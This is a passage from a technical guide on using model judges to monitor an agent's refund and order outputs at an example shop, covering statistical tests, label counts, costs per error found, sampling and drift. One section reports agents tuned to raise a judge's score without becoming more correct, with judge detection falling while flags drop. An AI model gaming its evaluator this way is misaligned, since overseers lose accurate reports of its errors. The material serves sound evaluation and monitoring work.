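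Feng and colleagues give a condition under which their test is more likely to pass a good agent than a test that uses only human labels. If the limit equals the true error rate, this condition matches the one Lee and colleagues found. In experiments with toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, their test did considerably better than human labels alone when the judge was reliable. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better still. Feng and colleagues prefer their own test partly because it shows how good the judge is, which can help a company choose a judge.

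The 5% risk is approximate, and Feng and colleagues warn that their test may be less exact with very few labels or rare failures. For a limit of 1%, the shop would do better to count errors in a large enough human sample and use an exact calculation.

### How many labels to collect

The number of labels the shop needs to estimate its error rate depends heavily on how it uses them. The table gives the number needed for a 95% interval of about one percentage point either way, if people review 2% of all outputs.

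| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 7,500 |
| Plain difference | 3,800 |
| Human labels alone | 1,800 |
| Weighted form | 1,500 |
| Separate samples of flagged and passed outputs | 900 |

At 200 reviews a day, separate samples would take the shop less than five days, while the Rogan–Gladen correction would take more than five weeks. The correction makes sense mainly when the shop can't label a random sample of current outputs and has good reason to think the judge's rates haven't changed.

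A reasonable plan is to review 80 flagged and 120 passed outputs a day for two weeks, and to use each week's labels for a different purpose. The first week would give the team about 166 confirmed errors, 394 false alarms and 10 missed errors. That is plenty of data for reducing false alarms but very little for improving detection, so the team should add planted errors to the tuning set.

During the second week, the team does not change the revised judge and uses the new labels only for measurement. If the judge were no better than before, the team could use 1,400 labels to estimate the error rate to within about 0.8 percentage points and the detection rate to within about 10. To measure the detection rate more precisely, the team should label more of the outputs the judge passed, because the main uncertainty is how many errors it misses. Labeling another 840 of these outputs would reduce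 the detection rate's margin of error from about 10 points to about 7.

To try another judge later, the shop can run it on the second week's outputs for $28 and compare its verdicts with the existing human labels. Those labels stop being a fair test once the team starts using them to choose or revise a judge, or if the agent or its requests change much.

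## What each method costs for every error it finds

A verdict from a model costs far less than a label from a person. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, human labels cost $0.083 each and GPT-5.2's labels about $0.001. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which an agentic judge cut evaluation time by about 97%, from 86 hours to 2. But the price of a verdict has little effect on the cost of finding wrong outputs, because most of the money goes to the people who review the outputs the judge flags.

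### Finding errors

When people at the shop review random outputs, they read 20 for every error they find, so each error costs $100. With the judge, the shop pays $200 a day for verdicts and $6,750 for people to review the 1,350 flags. This finds 400 errors, at about $17 each. The general formula is:

cost per error found = review price ÷ share of flags that are right + verdict price ÷ (error rate × detection rate)

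At the shop, the first term is $16.88 and the second is $0.50.

With either method, each error found costs more when the agent makes fewer errors. If only 0.5% of outputs were wrong, random review would cost $1,000 per error found. The judge would catch 40 errors and still raise 995 false alarms, so each error found would cost about $134.

The next table changes one thing at a time in the original example.

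| Change | Cost per error found |
|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of 5% instead of 10% | $11.40 |
| Free verdicts | $16.90 |
| No change | $17.40 |
| Three verdicts on every output | $18.40 |
| People also review 120 passed outputs a day | $18.80 |
| Reviewers recognise only 90% of the errors | $19.30 |
| Verdicts cost ten times as much | $21.90 |
| False-alarm rate of 20% | $29.30 |

The judge finds errors more cheaply than random review if a verdict costs less than the review price multiplied by the difference between the detection rate and the flag rate. At the shop, that limit is about $3.30 per verdict, so even a very expensive judge would cost less per error found than random review.

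A stricter judge can find more errors and still be poor value. Suppose the shop used the judges from the web-agent test in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, and they were as accurate on its outputs as in the test. Excluding the price of the judges' verdicts, each error found would cost about $20 with Kev-4B and $36 with pplx-decider. The larger model, pplx-decider, would find 60 more errors a day, but people would have to review 1,720 more flags, so each extra error would cost about $143.

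A second, stronger judge could regrade only the flagged outputs, which would cost the shop $54 a day at $0.04 per verdict. If it dismissed half of the false alarms and 5% of the real errors, the cost per error found would fall to about $12. Both shares are guesses, and the shop would have to measure them.

### What a verdict costs

Model providers charge for the tokens a judge reads and writes. The table applies the November 2026 prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* to two traces. The short one has 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words), and the judge writes 400 tokens about it. The long one has 145,000 tokens, and the judge writes 2,000.

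| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Short trace | Long trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.001 | $0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.02 | $0.31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.04 | $0.62 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.08 | $1.24 |

The shop's assumed $0.02 is therefore a realistic price for judging a short trace with a mid-range model. In September, OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6 Sol as Anthropic did for Sonnet. OpenAI's most expensive general model, GPT-6 Astra, would have cost $0.10 for the short trace.

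Haiku's price is five times higher for prompts above 100,000 tokens, and the table's figures include this increase. Cutting the long trace to just under that limit would reduce the cost of reading it from about $0.07 to $0.01. Anthropic also charges much less for text it has recently processed and stored. If 3,000 of the short trace's 8,000 tokens were the same instructions and policy every time, a Sonnet verdict would cost about $0.014 instead of $0.02, not counting the small charge for storing those tokens.

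The length of the long trace comes from the computer-use study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, where the average run had 55 steps, each with a screenshot. They estimated that judging 305 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting cost $250, or $0.82 per run. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning cost $0.03 per run, but it correctly judged whether the agent had completed a subgoal 84% of the time, compared with 94% for Sol. At its highest reasoning setting, Luna reached 91% for $0.05 per run. Paying for more reasoning from Luna was therefore better value than switching to the larger Sol, which added 3 percentage points of accuracy for another $0.77 per run.

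At the shop, each extra cent per verdict adds 25 cents to the cost of finding an error. At $0.82 per verdict, finding an error would cost about $37. That assumes people could still review such a long trace for $5, which is doubtful.

Model prices have fallen quickly. In July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens read (*OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*). By late September, OpenAI was charging $0.10 for GPT-6 Luna. The shop has little to gain from further cuts, since even free verdicts would save it only 50 cents per error found.

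Choosing the judge with the lower fee can raise the total cost. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured a fee of $12.18 per 1,000 short judgments for GPT-6 Astra and $0.044 for Jev, a decision model. At 10,000 short judgments a day, the difference is about $121, the price of 24 reviews at the shop. If GPT-6 Astra caught as many errors as Jev and raised at least 25 fewer false alarms a day, it would cost less overall.

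### What a review costs

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of labeling agents' traces in earlier projects, assuming a wage of $20 an hour. In one project, the first reviewer spent 35 minutes on a trace and four others checked it for 20 minutes each, which came to about $38 per trace. In another, three experts discussed the labels until they agreed, at about $9 per trace. Both projects did more than decide whether a run was right or wrong, so a simple verdict should take less time.

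At $20 an hour, the shop's $5 would buy 15 minutes of review, or less if it also had to cover training and supervision. Specialists cost far more. Unell and colleagues mention rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, or up to $125 for 15 minutes.

If each review cost $125, finding an error would cost about $420 with the judge and $2,500 with random review. The ratio is almost the same as before because people's time makes up most of the cost of both methods. If reviews cost as little as the TikTok labels, the figures would be $0.78 and $1.66. But those labels took about 25 seconds each, and nobody can check a refund against the payment records that fast.

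### Measuring the error rate

An organisation that only wants to know its error rate doesn't need a judge. At the shop, reviewing 200 random outputs costs $1,000. Reviewing 80 outputs that the judge flagged and 120 that it passed costs $1,200, including $200 for the judge's verdicts. This gives an estimate of the error rate with a standard error of 1.1 points, and random review would cost $2,000 to match that precision.

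The table shows the cost of a 95% interval of about ±1 percentage point, assuming that people review 2% of outputs. The cost includes the judge's verdicts on every output.

| Method | Reviews | Verdicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples of flagged and passed outputs | $4,500 | $900 | $5,400 |
| Human labels alone | $9,000 | none | $9,000 |
| Weighted form of prediction-powered inference | $7,500 | $1,500 | $9,000 |
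| Plain difference | $19,000 | $3,800 | $22,800 |
| Rogan–Gladen | $37,500 | $7,500 | $45,000 |

The weighted form needs fewer labels than human review alone, but the cost of the verdicts cancels the saving. At $0.02 per verdict, separate samples are clearly cheaper. If a verdict cost more than about $0.10, the shop would do better spending the money on more random reviews than on judging every output for this purpose.

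### When reviewing every flag pays

About 30% of flagged outputs are wrong, so a $5 review of a flagged output pays for itself if each error found saves the shop more than about $17. With the cost of the judge's verdicts included, judging every output and reviewing every flag breaks even at $17.40 per error found. Only 1.2% of passed outputs are wrong, so reviewing those pays for itself only if each error found saves more than about $430. If errors found save that much, the shop might as well have people review every output and do without the judge.

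The next table adds the loss from undetected errors to the daily cost of checking, on the assumption that finding an error prevents all the loss it would have caused.

| What the shop does | Each error costs $2 | Each error costs $60 | Each error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000 | $30,000 | $500,000 |
| Reviews 200 random outputs | $1,980 | $30,400 | $491,000 |
| Judges everything and reviews every flag | $7,150 | $12,950 | $106,950 |
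| Reviews everything | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Trivial errors, such as a missing tracking link, aren't worth finding individually, though the shop could still review a random sample occasionally to check that they remain trivial. If each error costs the shop $60, the judge is clearly worth its cost while the agent is fairly unreliable, but if the error rate fell below about 1.2%, finding an error would cost more than it saved.

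Some errors cost more than others, so the shop can apply the rule to each output and review it if the chance of an error multiplied by the money saved by catching it exceeds $5. If catching an error would save the full refund, a $500 refund is worth reviewing even when the judge passed it, but a $10 refund isn't, even when the judge flagged it.

Finding an error can save much less than the error cost. If the shop can recover only half of the money from a wrong refund, reviewing flags pays for itself only when the error costs at least about $35.

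If an action can't be undone, it has to be checked before it is carried out, which also delays correct outputs. Suppose each such delay costs the shop $10 in lost goodwill. Holding flagged actions for review then pays if an error costs more than about $41. Holding the passed actions for review as well pays if an error costs more than about $1,290.

Delay also matters after the agent has acted. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the day's 1,350 flags takes about 340 hours, or more than 40 people working full time. If the shop has staff for only 200 flag reviews a day, each error found costs about $20, but roughly 340 of the 400 flagged errors wait or never get a review. Accepting slower verdicts from the judge saves little by comparison. Anthropic halves its prices for requests that can wait for batch processing, which would save the shop $100 a day, or 25 cents for each error the judge catches.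 The discount isn't worth taking if the wait adds 25 cents or more to the average cost of an error.

All of these figures count each error separately, but one fault in the agent can cause many errors. Suppose one fault causes 50 of the shop's 500 daily errors. Finding one example of it costs about $1,000 with random review, or about $174 with review of flagged outputs if the judge catches this kind of error as often as others. The first example may be worth thousands of dollars because it lets the shop repair the fault, while the next 49 add little.

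### Running the judge on a sample

Some companies spend less on a model judge by having it grade only part of their traffic. Fiddler, which sells monitoring software, lets customers choose the share of traces to grade. It claims in its documentation that a sample of 5–20% is "often equivalent to full coverage for trend monitoring". Fiddler gives no measurements to support this rule of thumb, but the shop's numbers partly support it.

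If the judge graded a random 10% of outputs, the shop would pay $20 a day for verdicts instead of $200. The standard error of the daily flag rate would rise from 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points. If the agent's error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the flag rate would rise from 13.5% to 17%, and the shop would probably still notice within a day, but a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 15 days to detect instead of a day and a half. Both calculations assume that the judge's error rates stay the same.

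The sample also gives a good estimate of the error rate from human labels. If people reviewed 80 of the roughly 135 flagged outputs and 120 of the passed ones, the standard error would still be 1.1 points. The judge only has to grade enough outputs to estimate the share it flags. If it graded a tenth of the traffic, it would be a better use of the money than extra random reviews as long as each verdict cost less than a limit just under $0.90.

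With sampling, the judge would catch 40 individual errors a day instead of 400. Each would still cost about $17 to find, because the number of reviews would fall in proportion. The shop would save $180 on verdicts but lose the chance to correct 360 errors, so sampling makes little sense for short traces if people review the flags. If nobody reviews them, the shop can sample without losing anything it was using, because it would not have corrected those errors anyway.

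Fiddler advises judging at least 1,000 traces per reporting period and at least 1% of traffic. It recommends full coverage for low-volume applications, compliance checks and guardrails. As with human reviews, the number of verdicts matters more than the percentage. A 1% sample of the shop's outputs gives only 100 verdicts and about 13 flags a day, compared with 10,000 verdicts from a million outputs. To help users choose a sampling rate, Langfuse shows the past week's volume and the judge's estimated cost before the judge starts, according to Wochinger (2026), in *Set up production evaluations with ease*.

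Sampling saves much more money when traces are long. At $0.82 per verdict, judging all 10,000 outputs would cost $8,200 a day. The shop could instead judge all 300 large refunds and a random tenth of the other outputs for about $1,040 a day. It would miss most small errors but check every output where one error is expensive.

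## How long a calibrated judge stays reliable

The detection and false-alarm rates that the shop measures over two weeks apply to the requests, agent and judge from that period. Drift is a change in any of the three that makes those rates misleading. Customers may ask for different things, an update may make the agent fail in new ways, or the judge's model or instructions may change. The rates can also go out of date because the team has tuned the agent to get better scores from the judge.

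### What the flags can't reveal

Suppose the share of outputs that the shop's judge flags rises from 13.5% to about 15.5%. Either the agent or the judge may have changed. If the agent's error rate rises from 5% to 8% and the judge stays the same, the judge flags 15.6% of outputs (8% × 80% plus 92% × 10%). If the agent stays the same and the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 12%, the judge flags 15.4% (5% × 80% plus 95% × 12%). The two cases differ by only 20 flags a day, while chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 36.

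The number of flags can stay the same while the agent gets worse. Suppose an update adds 300 errors a day that the judge can't tell from correct outputs, so it flags only 10% of them, the same share as for correct outputs. It then flags 430 of the 800 errors and 920 of the 9,200 correct outputs, for the same total of 1,350 flags. The detection rate has fallen from 80% to 54%, but if the shop corrected the flag rate with the old rates, it would still estimate an error rate of 5%, when the true rate is now 8%.

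People can tell these cases apart by labelling a fresh random sample. The table shows how many errors they would find on an average day among 80 flagged and 120 passed outputs.

| What changed | Flags a day | Errors in 80 flagged outputs | Errors in 120 passed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,350 | 24 | 1.4 |
| Error rate rises to 8% | 1,560 | 33 | 2.3 |
| False-alarm rate rises to 12% | 1,540 | 21 | 1.4 |
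| 300 new errors that the judge can't recognise | 1,350 | 25 | 5.1 |

One day's reviews of flagged outputs are usually enough to tell whether the agent has got worse or the judge is raising more false alarms. The errors the judge misses are among the outputs it passes, and a few days of reviewing those would reveal them. A simple random sample would also work, though the shop would need about 380 reviews to notice a rise from 5% to 8%.

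### When the requests change

A judge's overall false-alarm rate can rise when the mix of requests changes, even if its rate for each kind of request stays the same. Suppose it flags 28% of correct outputs about gift returns and 8% of all other correct outputs. If gift returns make up a tenth of the correct outputs, the overall false-alarm rate is 10%. If their share rises to a fifth in January, the overall rate rises to 12%.

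Such a change may do the most harm to a judge tuned closely to recent outputs. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) used online-shopping conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. Software repeatedly rewrote the judges' instructions to bring their scores closer to the human ratings. Partway through each stream of 500 messages, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high and low ratings.

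All 12 combinations of judge and tuning method lost some of their advantage over the original instructions right after the change, and most later recovered only part of it. In one set of streams, a tuned judge's typical error was 58% smaller than with the original instructions before the change, 12% larger after it, and 25% smaller by the end, after further tuning.

Kleinkop and colleagues also tried retuning whenever recent errors rose, which did at least as well as retuning on a fixed schedule in seven of eight settings. But the software received a human rating immediately after every message, while the shop's reviewers label only 2% of outputs. A real company would notice the rise in errors later and have fewer ratings to retune with.

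### When the agent changes

A judge's ability to recognise errors can depend on which model made them. In Fiedler's biology comparison, one judge's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 38 percentage points on Qwen's answers but by only 9 on Gemma's. The 95% interval for the Gemma figure ran from −6 to 25 points, so the judge may have been unable to tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

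These were exam questions, and most updates change an agent less than replacing its model would. But even a small update can add a new kind of failure. If the shop lets its agent issue gift cards and the judge's instructions don't mention them, the judge may miss most gift card errors while still catching refund errors as well as before.

### When the judge changes

A judge may give different verdicts on the same outputs, even with the same instructions. In 2025, Scale AI, a company that builds agents for businesses, reported that the results of identical judge tests varied by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. Its experiments began with a chatbot for students and covered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A 15% relative increase would raise the shop's flag rate from 13.5% to 15.5%, about as much as if the agent's error rate had risen from 5% to 8%.

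Scale gives two explanations. Providers keep adjusting their models, and they process requests from many customers together in batches. Many large models use only some of their internal parts for each piece of text, and the other requests in the batch can affect which parts are used. A company can sometimes avoid the adjustments by choosing a fixed version of the model, but it can't control the batches.

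To make its results steadier, Scale uses three judges whose instructions mean the same thing but are worded slightly differently. It says that combining their results cut the variance by at least half. If "variance" has its statistical meaning here, halving it would reduce a typical swing of 15% to about 11%. Two extra verdicts per output would cost the shop another $400 a day. Combining the results also can't cancel a change that moves all three judges in the same direction, as a new model version might.

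The company ran these experiments itself, and other researchers have found more consistent judges. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) had 12 models judge the same datasets five times at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's answers least random. For every combination of model and instructions, the runs agreed at least 95.5% of the time.

A judge's totals can stay steady while its individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 requests, running the same test twice at temperature 0. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the requests. Pass-or-fail verdicts probably change less easily than close comparisons, but a steady flag rate still doesn't mean that the shop's judge would flag the same outputs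 if it graded them again. This matters little for the daily count, but a customer could go without a refund because the judge missed an error it might have caught on another run.

Editing a judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) reworded requests to 25 judges without changing the meaning and compared the effect with each judge's ordinary inconsistency. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with graded scores and by no more than 0.057 on the others. This is another reason to prefer pass-or-fail verdicts.

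A newer model can make a judge stricter, more lenient or useless. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several models score the same research proposals. Qwen became more lenient from version 3.5 to 3.6, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. A new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score but wrote a specific explanation for each, so a person reading only the explanations might not have noticed the repeated score. The same version could still tell good code from bad. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that upgrading a judge's model doesn't always make the judge more reliable.

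### When the agent is tuned to the judge

If a team keeps the version of its agent that the judge scores highest, the scores can rise without the agent becoming more correct. The winning version may make errors that the judge is more likely to miss.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes this in systems that automatically revise an agent's instructions to raise its score. In one case, the share of an agent's explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

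The study is a field report, not a controlled experiment. All the models came from one family, most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. Repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case, so a 57-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate part on code quality, a model labeled 39 of the 54 cases. Wahi's results show that the problem occurs in practice but not how common it is.

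Suppose tuning the shop's agent leaves its error rate at 5% but lowers the judge's detection rate from 80% to 50%. Missed errors would rise from 100 to 250 a day, but flags would fall from 1,350 to 1,200, which would make the agent appear to have improved. Human labels on a random sample would still show an error rate of about 5%. The team should therefore use human labels, not only the judge's score, to decide whether a new version is better.

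### A deployed judge followed over time

Few studies compare a judge with human labels after deployment. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does so at Netflix, where judges check short messages explaining why the service recommended a title. During a five-week test, the system handled hundreds of thousands of messages a week, and people labelled about 300 of them. At least three people rated each message, and the majority decided the correct label.

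The researchers measured how well the judge and each rater matched the majority. They allowed the judge to score at most two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure, such as the detection rate. The judge stayed within this limit every week, including on newly added titles, so the team never had to retune it.

This is encouraging, but the limit allows a real decline. If three raters detected 95%, 90% and 85% of the bad messages, the judge's detection rate could fall to 80% without raising an alert. If they detected 95%, 85% and 75%, it could fall to 65%. Kong and colleagues chose a flexible limit to avoid penalising the judge for cases that people also find hard. A company that needs a particular detection rate should also set a fixed minimum.

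The weekly reviews also revealed problems that didn't show up in the agreement scores. Some messages met every criterion but were still confusing, and some comparisons between stand-up specials ignored large cultural differences. When such problems recurred, the experts revised the guidelines for both the raters and the judge.

Kong and colleagues say their experiments ran for months, not years, so they can't tell how slower changes would affect the judge. Their judge also graded short messages, not an agent's traces. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of judges, reports tests that were all run within five weeks and haven't yet been repeated. It also warns that providers sometimes change hosted models without notice. There seems to be no published basis for assuming that the calibration of an agent's judge lasts six months, or any other fixed period.

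### A maintenance routine

Nobody can predict how long a calibration will last, so the team needs to check regularly whether it still holds. No single check detects every kind of drift.

| Part of the routine | What it does | What it misses | Cost at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions of the agent's and judge's models | Prevents most unannounced changes | New requests and new failures | None |
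| Frozen set of labelled outputs, rerun daily | Detects a change in the judge | Changes in the requests or the agent | $24 a day |
| Continuing random human sample | Detects new failures, harder requests and an agent tuned to the judge | Very rare failures | $1,000 a day |
| Recalibration after every change to the agent or judge | Detects how a known change affected the judge's rates | Changes nobody knows about | About $28 for a new judge, a week of new labels for a new agent |

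Teams can't always fix the judge's version, because some providers can switch an existing model name to a different model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) checked for this by having each of its 12 judges score the same 12 essays at the start, at the change of day and at the end of the study. Rescoring 12 cases may reveal that a model was replaced, but 12 is too few to detect a two-point rise in false alarms.

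The shop could build a frozen set from 1,000 correct outputs, of which the judge flags 100, and 200 wrong ones, of which it flags 160. It should store the records and policy that applied to each output, so that the judge receives the same evidence every time. If the judge later flags 120 of the correct outputs, the cause can't be the agent or its customers. If chance alone reverses 4% of verdicts between runs, the number of false alarms would typically move by about six, so chance would be unlikely to explain a rise of 20. With only 200 correct outputs, the same increase in the false alarm rate would add four false alarms, which would be hard to distinguish from the typical movement of about three.

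Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a similar method on simulated streams of chatbot answers, replacing one Gemini model with another as the judge. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs when it had 200 labelled answers and the judge rescored one of them after every five new items. With 50 labelled answers and one rescored after every 20 new items, it detected the switch in only 4 runs. On a second dataset, of summaries, the two setups detected it in 50 and 4 runs. When Li simulated a larger change that made the judge harsher, the method with the smaller set often detected it too late, and wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the chatbot data.

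Testing too often can also cause false alarms. Li found that a common method, which runs a new statistical test after every result, gave a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Each test had only a small chance of a false alarm, but running many tests made at least one likely. If the shop tested its frozen set daily at the usual 5% level, it would get about 18 false alarms a year. Reacting only to changes of more than three standard errors would reduce this to about one.

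If the judge's results on the frozen set stay steady but the flag rate on live traffic changes, the requests or the agent have probably changed. The daily samples of 80 flagged and 120 passed outputs show whether the agent is making more errors. The estimate from these samples stays valid during drift, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid when the agent's error rate changes but not when the judge's error rates do. If the shop changes its return policy, people have to relabel the affected outputs in the frozen set.

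The shop can test a new judge on the existing human labels before switching to it. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 verdicts. It checks, in order, whether the new judge still distinguishes good work from bad, whether it ranks the work differently, and whether it is merely stricter or more lenient. Only the last problem calls for a simple correction. But a small test can understate the change. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, scores shifted by 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 test proposals and by 0.73 on a larger set.

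After a change to the agent, people have to label new outputs. If the team also retunes the judge, it needs a separate set of labels to test the retuned version. Wahi's code-quality judge matched 80% of the labels on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on all 54 cases. If the shop updates the agent every week, it will never be able to measure the judge's detection rate much more precisely than to within 10 percentage points.
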